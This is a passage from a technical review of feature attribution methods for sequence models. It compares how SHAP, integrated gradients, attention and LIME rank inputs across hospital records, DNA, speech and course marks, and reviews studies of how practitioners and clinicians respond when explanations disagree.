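With two categories, two random rankings match half the time. Four categories have 24 possible orders, so two random rankings match exactly about 4% of the time. One in six pairs of random rankings of four categories has a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67, which means that at most one neighbouring pair has changed places. A chance match becomes more likely when a study compares several methods. If four methods all ranked four categories at random, at least one of the six pairs of methods would match exactly 23% of the time.

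Comparing the rankings record by record gives more data than comparing two overall rankings. It can show that the methods agree more than chance would predict, but not why they agree. If every method uses absolute sums and laboratory tests fill most of the cells, all of them may rank laboratory tests first because that category is the largest. Researchers can check for this by including a ranking based only on the number of cells. If that ranking matches the SHAP ranking as closely as the IG ranking does, the agreement between SHAP and IG is weak evidence about the model.

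Category scores should also come with intervals. One way is to draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, recompute the scores, and repeat many times. Each draw should include all of a patient's cells, because cells from the same patient are not independent. For deciding whether one category ranks above another, an interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than two separate intervals. Shanbhag and colleagues also recommend repeated resampling to get confidence bounds for group attributions.

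Researchers should repeat the whole calculation for models trained with different seeds, because resampling patients does not capture the variation between training runs. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on chance differences in training, especially when two categories carry the same information. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with three groups of ten inputs, and made two of the groups nearly identical. They then trained a model on each group alone to find the most predictive one. Over 100 resamples, one of the near-identical groups came first 46 times and the other 54 times, a near tie that a single run would not have shown.

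### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) computes Shapley values for whole features and whole events in a sequence. It scores a feature by replacing it with its training average at every event, and scores an event by replacing all of that event's features in the same way. Each set of scores adds up to the model's output minus its output for an entirely average sequence. Replacing several features together would extend the method to categories.

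Long histories still have too many events for exact calculation. TimeSHAP therefore splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, computes the Shapley values of these two parts from four model runs, and moves the split back one event at a time. When the older part's value falls below a tolerance, it treats that part as a single player. The table gives results for 1,000 sequences. The last column is the standard deviation of the event scores over ten runs, divided by their mean.

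| Tolerance | Median number of events scored | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Bento and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.025, at which the standard deviation was still almost as large as the mean. Events with scores near zero may partly explain this. The grouping rule relies on a signed sum, so two old events with strong opposite effects can cancel out and go unnoticed within the group.

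The classifier in their study was a gated recurrent unit network, a relative of the LSTM. It detects bank account takeovers from a history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. For the sequences it flagged, the current event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The highest-scoring features were transaction type (0.29), event type (0.092) and the client's age (0.090). A later audit found that the model's false positive rates differed for older clients.

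Several features describing internet addresses and locations scored between 0.03 and 0.08 each. Their signed sum is at least 0.11, so as one category they would rank above event type and age, although none of them does individually. Two other features scored zero in every sequence because their values never changed and so always equalled their baselines.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive care models that make a new prediction at every time step. It explains each prediction using only the data available up to that time, so a category's rank can change during a patient's stay.

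### Groups and segments derived from data

TimeSHAP groups cells along one axis at a time. GroupSegment-SHAP, the block-based method of Kim and Park, groups them along both axes in three steps:

1. Measure the statistical dependence between every pair of variables in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster the variables into groups.
2. Within each group, divide the record to be explained wherever the distribution of values changes sharply.
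3. Estimate a Shapley value for each resulting block by switching the blocks on in random orders, with average values in place of absent blocks.

The blocks do not overlap, so adding up the scores of a group's blocks gives a score for that group of variables. On average, there were 96.9% fewer blocks than cells.

Kim and Park tested the method on LSTMs by deleting the highest-scoring cells and measuring how much the prediction error increased. On smartphone recordings of human activities, the area under the resulting curve was 3.96, compared with 3.45 for the best of five other SHAP methods. On electrocardiograms it was 0.171, compared with 0.132. They also ablated the method itself on a model that predicts the load of a power transformer. Scoring the variables separately lowered the area from 25.9 to 18.2, and replacing the detected segments with the same number of fixed windows lowered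 it to 23.3.

The smaller role of segmentation fits the results of Papadeas and colleagues, who compared eight ways of dividing a time series for SHAP. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the method of choosing them did, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than more elaborate ones.

GroupSegment-SHAP's groups do not always match the categories a user has in mind. In the smartphone data, one group combines acceleration along one axis with rotation about another, so its score does not show whether the accelerometer or the gyroscope matters more. The method also forms groups from the data alone, so two correlated variables end up together even if the classifier uses only one of them.

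Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, segment event logs, which record the steps of a business process. They estimate how often each activity directly follows another, then split a case wherever an unusual transition occurs. In a loan process, for example, the step from validating an application to creating an offer could mark a boundary. A penalty for each boundary keeps the algorithm from splitting cases too often. KernelSHAP then scores the segments instead of individual events.

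In one experiment, an LSTM used the first 30 events of a loan application to predict whether it would end in acceptance or cancellation. To explain the predictions, an algorithm divided each case into about eight segments, which reduces the number of possible subsets from about a billion to 256. Segments with repeated loan offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, a pattern that is hard to see when each offer has its own score.

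Sahatova and colleagues conclude that event scores are slightly more faithful than segment scores, but their results on this log support that only for predicted cancellations. For predicted acceptances, replacing the most important segments changed the prediction by 1.28 times its original value on average, compared with 0.91 for the most important events, although both figures varied greatly between cases. Replacing the unimportant segments changed the prediction by 0.23 times its original value, compared with 0.53 for the unimportant events.

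Segments are harder to average across cases than named categories are. In a Dutch municipality's log of 283 activities, most transitions were rare, so the algorithm cut the cases into about 13 segments of roughly two events each. Nearly every case had its own pattern of segments, which left no common units to rank.

### Separating value from position

A medication can affect a prediction because the patient received it or because of when the patient received it. SHAP, IG and ablation normally keep every input in its place, so their scores combine the two effects. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate them by also rearranging the sequence. Let $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ be the average effect of adding input $i$ at position $\ell$, over random subsets and random orders of the other inputs. With $d$ positions and $\bar\ell$ as their mean, OrdShap computes

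$$\text{VI}_i=\frac1d\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\gamma_{i,\ell},\qquad \text{PI}_i=\frac{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)\,(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\text{VI}_i)}{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)^2}.$$

The value importance VI is the average of the effects over all positions. The position importance PI is the slope of a straight line fitted to the effects, so PI is positive if the input raises the output more when it comes later in the sequence.

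In a toy example from Hill and colleagues, hats are worth 3 points each, but only if they come after a bag. A sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves is worth zero, as is every subset of it in the same order, so all ordinary Shapley values are zero. Averaging over all orders gives each hat a value importance of 0.75 and the bag 2.25. The gloves get zero because gloves are worth points only as a left and right pair.

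Separating the importance of an input's value from that of its position changed the explanation of a hospital record for which a BERT model predicted a stay of less than three days. KernelSHAP gave a high score to a bedside glucose test, but OrdShap attributed most of the test's importance to its position late in the sequence. Potassium chloride, a treatment for a usually minor deficiency, had high value importance but a relatively low KernelSHAP score because of its position. Category rankings can also mix the two effects. If most medications come near the end of a record, their total score may reflect their position as well as the drugs themselves.

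Rearranging a record can create impossible histories, such as a treatment that comes before the test that prompted it. Hill and colleagues describe an extension that keeps chosen subsequences in order. Position importance also assumes a straight-line trend, so an input that matters only in the middle of a sequence can have a slope of zero.

Hill and colleagues also compared IG, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out on the same four BERT classifiers of hospital records. They masked the highest-ranked tokens, shuffled the sequence and measured how often the model still made its original prediction. A better ranking gives a smaller area under the resulting curve.

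| Task | IG | KernelSHAP | Leave-one-out | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.618 | 0.821 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.759 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.866 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.481 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.694 |

The three methods scored within 0.014 of one another on every task. They could still rank tokens differently, because different sets of tokens can carry the same information. The tokens represent laboratory tests, infusions and medications. Adding up each method's token scores by type would give three rankings of these categories for the same model, but Hill and colleagues evaluated only the tokens.

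## Results on clinical, genomic, speech and other sequence data

Hospital records, DNA, speech and course marks contain no planted signals, so researchers in these fields check explanations with removal tests, lists of medical risk factors, databases of DNA patterns or repeated training runs. None of the main studies covers all four methods.

### Removal tests on hospital records

Fan and colleagues trained three networks on each of their three MIMIC-IV tasks (death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis). StageNet is a recurrent network designed to track the stage of a patient's illness, StageAttn is StageNet with an added attention layer, and the third network is a transformer. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods. Chefer and colleagues' version of gradient-weighted attention requires an attention layer, so it applies to only six of the nine combinations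 of model and task.

Each cell in the table gives the number of combinations in which the row's method beat the column's, scored by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

| Method | IG | KernelSHAP | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| IG | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 2 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
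| DeepLIFT | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

The comparison with the random ranking is the firmest result. If a method were no better than random, it would win all nine combinations only 0.2% of the time. The order of the best methods is much less certain. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least seven of nine combinations 9% of the time and at least four of six 34% of the time. The combinations also share patients and architectures, so they are not independent trials. Counting wins also treats a narrow win the same as a large one.

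The wins come from a removal score, so they show which method's top-ranked inputs change the output most when replaced in one particular way. Replacing the inputs differently could change the order of the methods, as it did in the time series tests by Baer and colleagues. The wins also don't measure how similar the methods' rankings are.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention, used properly, explains predictions faithfully and efficiently. This conclusion covers only attention weighted by gradients, because they did not test raw attention weights. The main exception was the transformer for length of stay, and they attribute this exception to poor training. Its accuracy was only 24%, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two models.

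Adding an attention layer to StageNet did little harm to its predictive performance. On mortality, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.696 with the layer and 0.687 without it. On ketoacidosis, the area hardly changed, although the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06. A team building a new model could therefore add an attention layer to reduce the computation needed to explain it.

The methods differ more in run time than in faithfulness. For the full set of mortality predictions, LIME would take an estimated 64 hours and KernelSHAP 300. IG was 36% faster than LIME, which implies somewhat over 40 hours, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than IG, or about three hours. Fan and colleagues recommend against KernelSHAP and LIME for clinical models partly because they are slow. Speed matters when explaining predictions for whole populations, but an eight-second wait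 is acceptable for a doctor who wants to understand one patient's prediction.

### Known risk factors in insurance claims

In *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) compared explanations with risk factors from the literature and from clinicians, which requires medical knowledge that a removal test does not. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer on Medicare claims to predict infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes serious bowel infections in hospitals. For a patient whose record contained $N$ known risk factors, an explanation's score was the share of those factors that appeared among its $N$ highest-ranked events.

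Before using real claims data, they tested the methods on synthetic patient histories with known causes. In one dataset, only the presence of certain events mattered, while in the other, recent events also counted more than older ones.

| Explanation of the LSTM | Synthetic, presence only | Synthetic, with timing | Medicare claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 | 0.305 |
| LRP | 0.993 | 0.818 | 0.264 |
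| Attention weights | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.017 |

About 90% of the events in the synthetic histories were noise, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.1. The attention weights did little better, even though the network predicted the outcomes well. An LSTM with self-attention scored 0.85 and 0.526 on the synthetic data, so the type of attention layer matters. SHAP and LRP still did better on both datasets.

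The much lower scores for SHAP and LRP on real claims could reflect how they were scored rather than less faithful explanations. Many patients had only one known risk factor, and a method got credit only if it ranked that event first. The list of risk factors also left out some events that predict infection. One of the highest-ranked events, a laboratory test for infectious agents, was not on it. Doctors presumably order such a test when they already suspect an infection, so it would help a network predict one. If the network relied on the test, a faithful explanation would rank it highly and score lower as a result.

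Cheong and colleagues also report that 12 of the 30 most important events overall were known risk factors. This is no evidence that the explanations found the right events, because nearly half of the roughly 1,000 events in the model's vocabulary were known risk factors, so 30 events chosen at random would include 14 or 15 on average.

In a further experiment on synthetic data, a slightly too large LSTM with a high learning rate lost agreement with the known causes, although its predictions remained good. Cheong and colleagues advise developers to consider agreement with known features as well as accuracy when deciding when to stop training. This may produce a more sensible model, but if developers select a model because its explanations match a list of risk factors, a later match with the same list is not independent evidence.

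### Known motifs in DNA

Genomics offers a more precise reference. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, usually at short patterns called motifs. Databases describe many of these motifs, and some also record where in the genome each factor binds.

Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, compared explanations of DNABERT-2, a transformer similar to BERT but trained on the DNA of many species, with explanations of convolutional networks. They fine-tuned DNABERT-2 for two tasks: recognising human promoters (the regions where the reading of a gene begins) in sequences of 251 DNA letters, and recognising fruit fly enhancers (which regulate genes) in sequences with a median length of 2,142 letters. DNABERT-2 was 94% accurate on promoters and 78% on enhancers, while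 the convolutional networks reached 85% and 77%.

They explained DNABERT-2 with AttnLRP and the convolutional networks with ordinary LRP, so the study does not test SHAP, IG or attention weights. But it illustrates a problem that any of these methods would face. DNABERT-2 reads tokens of several letters, while the convolutional networks read single letters. A score of 0.8 for a four-letter token can become either 0.8 or 0.2 for each letter. Only the second preserves the total, but the first gave better agreement between the two models.

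The measure of agreement was the continuous Jaccard similarity,

$$\text{CJ}(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v_i)\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\min(|v_i|,|w_i|)}{\sum_i\max(|v_i|,|w_i|)},$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the two lists of scores. It is 1 for identical scores and −1 for scores of the same size with opposite signs. Similarity was mostly positive on promoters and closer to zero on the longer enhancers. Since both the network and the explanation method changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

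AttnLRP also gave much of the relevance to the two special tokens that mark the start and end of the sequence. Kurth and colleagues removed these tokens from the explanation and rescaled the remaining scores to lie between −1 and 1. The scores for the DNA letters therefore no longer add up to the model's output, and a biologist can't tell from them how much relevance the method gave to the special tokens.

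In a removal test, replacing the top-ranked letters with unknown ones or with their chemical complements generally lowered DNABERT-2's prediction more than that of the convolutional networks. On enhancers, however, changing only a few letters affected the convolutional network more. Kurth and colleagues conclude that the explanations of both kinds of model are similarly faithful. But Edin and colleagues showed with their linear models that equally good explanations can get different removal scores on different models. Better evidence comes from replacing the lowest-ranked letters first, which changed either model's prediction only slightly when up to 20% of the sequence was replaced.

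For the comparison with known biology, one program grouped high-scoring regions into patterns, and another searched JASPAR, a database of motifs, for significant matches. Every pattern from DNABERT-2 matched a known motif. On enhancers, both models had the same best match.

Such a match shows that the highlighted DNA resembles a motif, but not that a protein binds there or that the model detects the motif as such. For promoters, the explanations highlighted stretches rich in the bases G and C, which resemble known GC-rich motifs. But G and C made up 62% of the promoter sequences and only 48% of the others, so a model could classify many sequences from their overall composition. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that some matches may be spurious, although they also present the matches as evidence against confounding artefacts.

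Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used the stricter test of whether an explanation highlights where the protein binds. They fine-tuned DNABERT-2, the convolutional model HyenaDNA and NTv3, which combines convolution with attention, to predict the binding of five transcription factors. Their five explanation methods were IG, DeepLIFT, LIME, in silico mutagenesis and a measure of how strongly positions depend on one another. In silico mutagenesis changes one DNA letter at a time and records the change in output, much like leave-one-out.

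Agreement between the methods was low. The highest mean Spearman's rho for any pair was 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME. For the 20 highest-ranked positions, the Jaccard index reached 0.494 for DeepLIFT and IG, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20. Zhou and colleagues misread this index as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. The methods agree considerably better on the top positions than the low rank correlations suggest.

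Zhou and colleagues checked the location by finding the stretch of DNA with the highest total score and measuring its overlap with the recorded binding site. The results below are for NTv3.

| Transcription factor | Reason for including it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap with the binding site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95% | Median above 0.5 for all methods |
| MAX | Clear motif | 89% | Median mostly 0.2–0.4 |
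| GATA1 | Short motif of about six letters | 94% | Median mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in GC-rich regions | 87% | Near zero |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | 85% | Near zero |

The failures on SP1 and TBP may have occurred because the methods missed the motif that the model used, or because the model relied on the composition of the surrounding DNA. In the second case, a faithful explanation should not highlight the motif. Zhou and colleagues suspect that composition is responsible, but they count the result against the explanation methods. Even if a motif is correctly identified as the site where the protein binds, it explains the model's prediction only if the model uses it.

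Their removal test is inconclusive. For SP1 and TBP, the area under the deletion curve was close to 1 for every method, so masking the top-ranked positions hardly lowered the predicted probability. The rankings may all have been poor, the evidence may have been spread over the whole sequence, or the model may treat masked DNA as a likely binding site. Testing the model on sequences that keep the composition but scramble the motif would help distinguish these possibilities.

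In the promoter experiment, highlighting GC-rich regions counted as agreement with known biology, but in the SP1 experiment, highlighting GC-rich DNA outside the binding site would count as an error. A method that tends to highlight GC-rich DNA could therefore pass the first genomic study's test and fail the second's.

### Agreement between training runs in speech

Most speech tasks have no equivalent of a motif database. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether an explanation stays the same after the model is retrained. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a transformer that reads raw sound through a convolutional front end, with nine random seeds for each task. The tasks were identifying the speaker's gender, telling 40 speakers apart, and recognising the action, object and location in a spoken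 command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

Shen and colleagues used plain gradients, IG, LIME and ablation, with silence as the baseline where one was needed. For every pair of training runs, they calculated how much the top 20% of inputs overlapped. With random scores, the overlap would be about 20%.

The researchers used three versions of the sound as the input: a waveform, which has 16,000 values per second; a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time; and the output of the convolutional front end, which is more processed. They kept the front end fixed during fine-tuning, so its output was identical in all nine models.

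Most overlaps were below 60%, whatever the type of input. IG was usually the most stable method, but its overlap did not exceed 50% on most tasks. Its best result was a median overlap of about 70% for gender, using the output of the front end, but this varied widely between pairs of runs. LIME was often barely above chance. The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input.

Combining the scores into longer units did not help. Shen and colleagues summed the scores within 20-millisecond frames and averaged them within words, but the overlap on spoken commands stayed below 60%. When they removed whole words instead, the overlap for commands rose sharply, especially for the action and the object, but the overlap for gender and speaker identity did not become consistently high.

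Averaging attribution scores within a word does not measure the effect of removing the whole word. If LIME or ablation silences 10 milliseconds of "lights", the rest of the word remains audible, and the output may hardly change. Averaging many of these small, noisy effects cannot recover the effect of losing the entire word. Summed scores and group ablation differ in the same way for categories in a hospital record. Removing words works well for commands because a few words determine the answer, but it is less suited to tasks that depend on the speaker's voice, which is present throughout the recording.

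Low overlap does not necessarily mean that a method's explanations are unfaithful. Shen and colleagues assume that models with the same starting point and nearly the same predictions rely on similar inputs. The shared starting point makes this plausible, but Müller and colleagues found that BiLSTMs with almost identical predictions could have very different explanations. For example, two speaker classifiers might detect the same voice from different parts of a sentence, in which case faithful explanations would differ. High overlap does not prove faithfulness either, since a method that always highlighted the first fifth of a recording would score 100%. Shen and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a test of reliability and leave validity to other tests.

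### Course marks that arrive over a semester

Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, compared GradientSHAP with counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. Their model, a bidirectional gated recurrent unit network, read up to 42 marks in chronological order and predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a computer science course. The data covered 244 students over four semesters, and the 67 students from the last semester formed the test set. After reading 24 marks, the model identified 19 of the 24 test students who finished below a C and wrongly flagged one other.

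The counterfactual method, DiCE, searches for several different small sets of mark changes that would reverse the prediction. An assessment's importance is the share of these sets in which its mark changes. GradientSHAP divides the predicted probability among the assessments, so the two methods can rank assessments differently without either being wrong. Moving the threshold between "pass" and "fail" affects DiCE but not GradientSHAP.

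As more marks arrived, Kendall's tau between the two rankings fell and levelled off near 0.2. The share of assessments with exactly the same rank fell almost to zero, partly because the share expected to match by chance shrinks as rankings get longer. Two random rankings match in one position on average, which is 20% of five assessments but 2% of 42. Tau has an expected value of zero for random rankings of any length, so its decline is better evidence of growing disagreement.

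Lu and colleagues also compared each method's early rankings with its ranking at the end of the semester. Tau was around 0.4 for GradientSHAP from the fifteenth mark on and around 0.6 for DiCE. DiCE's greater stability may partly reflect ties, since counterfactuals that change only a few assessments leave the rest with zero importance. After 20 marks, about half of the assessments marked so far were in the student's final top 20, which is close to the 48% expected from a random ranking of all 42.

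Despite the low correlation, both methods ranked Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6 among the most influential early assessments. Lu and colleagues take this agreement as a reason for more confidence in these assessments, but not as evidence that they cause students to pass or fail.

The grading rules provide a check that the other domains lack. By the end of the semester, the 42 marks determine the course grade. The two exams together make up 40% of it, as do the 14 homework assignments, so each exam is worth seven assignments if the two exams count equally. A model that had learned this formula should depend mainly on the exams once both marks are available, but GradientSHAP's three highest-ranked assessments came from before the midterm. Unless the explanations are wrong, the network uses a different rule from the one that produced the grades.

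The training procedure may account for this. Lu and colleagues trained the network on 42 versions of each student's record, one cut off after each mark. Homework 1 appears in 41 of these versions and Homework 14 in only two, so the network had far more opportunity to learn from early assignments. An instructor who concludes that Homework 1 matters more than Homework 14 may therefore be partly misled by the training procedure.

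### What recurs across domains and architectures

The domains use different checks, and a poor result on each has an explanation other than a poor attribution method.

| Data | Check on the explanation | Another possible reason for a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Change in output after removing inputs | Redundant inputs or an unsuitable replacement |
| Insurance claims | Known risk factors | The model uses events that are not on the list |
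| DNA | Known motifs and binding sites | The model uses the composition of the whole sequence |
| Speech | Explanations from other training runs | The runs learned different cues |
| Course marks | A second explanation method | The two methods answer different questions |

Two checks are more informative than one if they have different weaknesses. A DNA region that matches a binding site and whose removal lowers the prediction is a better candidate than one that passes only one test. Laboratory experiments can add evidence about the biology, but not about what the network computes, and they are rare. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers and found that nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate explanations, while under 3% used laboratory experiments.

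In both DNA and speech, the explanation methods did best when a short, identifiable part of the sequence determined the class. CTCF has a long, clear motif, and a spoken command contains a few decisive words. They did worse when the evidence was probably spread out, as in the composition of DNA or the sound of a voice. This pattern appeared in both a hybrid genome model and a speech transformer, so it is not specific to one architecture. It is also consistent with the effect of redundancy on ablation.

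IG did better than LIME in several settings. It beat LIME on all nine combinations of clinical model and task, which included recurrent networks and transformers, and was generally more stable across speech models. In the genomic removal tests on NTv3, IG had the best deletion scores for most transcription factors. LIME may have done worse partly because of limited computation. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 altered records per explanation, and even a three-second recording divided into 10-millisecond pieces has 300 inputs.

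IG is not the better method for every question. When Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text, LIME, using 3,000 altered texts per explanation, identified the shortcuts BERT used more accurately than IG did. The clinical and genomic tests measured the effect of removing inputs, the speech test measured stability, and the shortcut test measured whether a method found a token that the model was known to use.

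The evidence on attention is more consistent. Raw weights were close to chance on the synthetic patient histories, in line with the weak results for LSTMs on text, whereas gradient-weighted attention was competitive with IG on hospital records. The two clinical studies used different models and different checks, so comparing them does not show how much the gradients improved the explanations. Testing both versions on the same StageAttn network would show this with little extra computation, because gradient-weighted attention already uses the raw weights.

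## What practitioners do when explanations disagree

When a bank or hospital explains one prediction with two methods and gets different rankings, it usually has no planted signal to check them against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how data scientists handle such disagreements. They conducted interviews, measured how often six methods disagree, and then asked people to choose between conflicting explanations. The six methods were KernelSHAP, LIME, IG, plain gradients, gradient-times-input and SmoothGrad, so the study covers neither attention weights nor ablation.

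### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for three American companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement. Data scientists who run only one method can't see such disagreement. The researchers recruited the interviewees through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so the 84% figure describes specialists.

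| What interviewees look at | Number of interviewees | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 | Feature agreement |
| Whether top features have the same sign | 19 | Sign agreement |
| The order of the top features | 18 | Rank agreement |
| The order of particular features of interest | 16 | Pairwise rank agreement, rank correlation |

Interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features. Nearly all of them (24) ignored differences in scores, because the methods' scores don't mean the same thing. Conflicting signs were more serious. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

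Feature agreement is the top-*k* overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, and a sixth measure, signed rank agreement, also requires the same sign. Both are very strict. If one method puts an extra word first and then lists the other method's words in the same order, the two share ten of their top 11 words but have a rank agreement of zero. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods order the same way. Without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so 0.5 is expected by chance.

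### Disagreement on tables, text and images

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort AG News items into four topics with 91% accuracy, and explained its predictions for all 7,600 test items. They compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random rankings would score about 0.02, so the low figure partly reflects how strict the measure is. Gradient-based methods agreed better with one another. For example, feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient-times-input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

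The average Spearman's rho with the other methods was 0.27 for LIME and only 0.11 for KernelSHAP. Both used 500 altered texts per explanation, and the researchers saw no significant change in the scores with more. However, Müller and colleagues had found KernelSHAP still unstable on AG News with 300 samples, so noise may explain some of its low correlation.

The methods agreed better on tabular data, which included COMPAS (seven features per defendant) and a German credit dataset (20 per applicant). Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with IG, but the two pairs agreed only weakly with each other. This fits Koenen and Wright's distinction between sensitivity to small changes and contribution relative to a baseline. On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but each list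 held five of the seven features, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image regions, and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement. Their comparison can't establish this, because LIME and KernelSHAP are also far more similar as methods than IG and SmoothGrad are.

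### Choosing between two explanations

The online study also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of them had taken part in the interviews, so the two parts are not independent. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, drawn from 15 possible pairs of methods. That makes at most 125 responses, or about eight per pair.

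In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. How representative this figure is depends on how the researchers selected the examples, which they describe inconsistently. In the main text they write that they chose explanations with high disagreement, but in the appendix they write that they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair.

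When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient-times-input 7%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

- One method had better theory behind it or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data (23%).

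None of these reasons concerns what the network computed. One participant remarked that gradient-times-input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on race, anyone who preferred a more intuitive explanation would miss it.

The study doesn't define correct answers, so it can't show whether KernelSHAP was a good choice. Some pairs may have no correct answer because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of plain gradients and KernelSHAP, one of the 15 pairs. One participant who answered "it depends" correctly explained that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand how the model behaves close to this defendant.

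People use explanations for different purposes. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Zhou and colleagues, 59% had used explanations in a recent project to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust and 53% to debug a model. A developer debugging a model needs to know what that model computes, but someone looking for patterns in data may be satisfied with any accurate model.

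Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants resolve disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements, seven relied on personal rules such as picking a favourite method or the best-documented software, five had no way of resolving them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

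### Effects on trust and decisions

Clinicians may care less about conflicting explanations than data scientists do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger a deterioration alarm. Two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list it. For another patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

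The disagreements did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. Most treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, whichever factor was ranked first. But twelve said they trust a tool more when it fits their own reasoning, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion, but that information out of context would make them less certain.

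Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the study left out the situation in which an explanation matters most, when nobody at the bedside yet knows whether an alert is false. Two incompatible explanations might then be a reason to doubt the alert. Rahman and colleagues also recorded opinions about a desktop prototype, not decisions about patients. An explanation that omits the vital sign behind the later alarm may still be accurate about the model, which may have predicted the alarm from something else.

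Other studies suggest that the choice of method alone affects trust. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), 55% of participants who saw LIME explanations found them good enough to trust the predictions, compared with 32% of those who saw SHAP. The percentages fit groups of about 20 people, so the gap could be due to chance. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) reports a similar preference for LIME over SHAP, SmoothGrad and IG. It also reports that LIME made participants' decisions less fair by objective measures, although their own answers suggested otherwise. A team that shows users whichever explanation they trust most may therefore make their decisions less fair.

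Deliberately showing people arguments both for and against a model's answer can keep them from trusting it too much. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants who used a model to spot deceptive reviews over-relied on it less often when they saw an explanation that argued against its prediction. The researchers used only one task and chose examples that were difficult for the model, so doubt was often justified. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures what share of the answers people accept are wrong. This share was lowest when a language model presented the case both for and against its answer, and very high when it presented only the case in favour.

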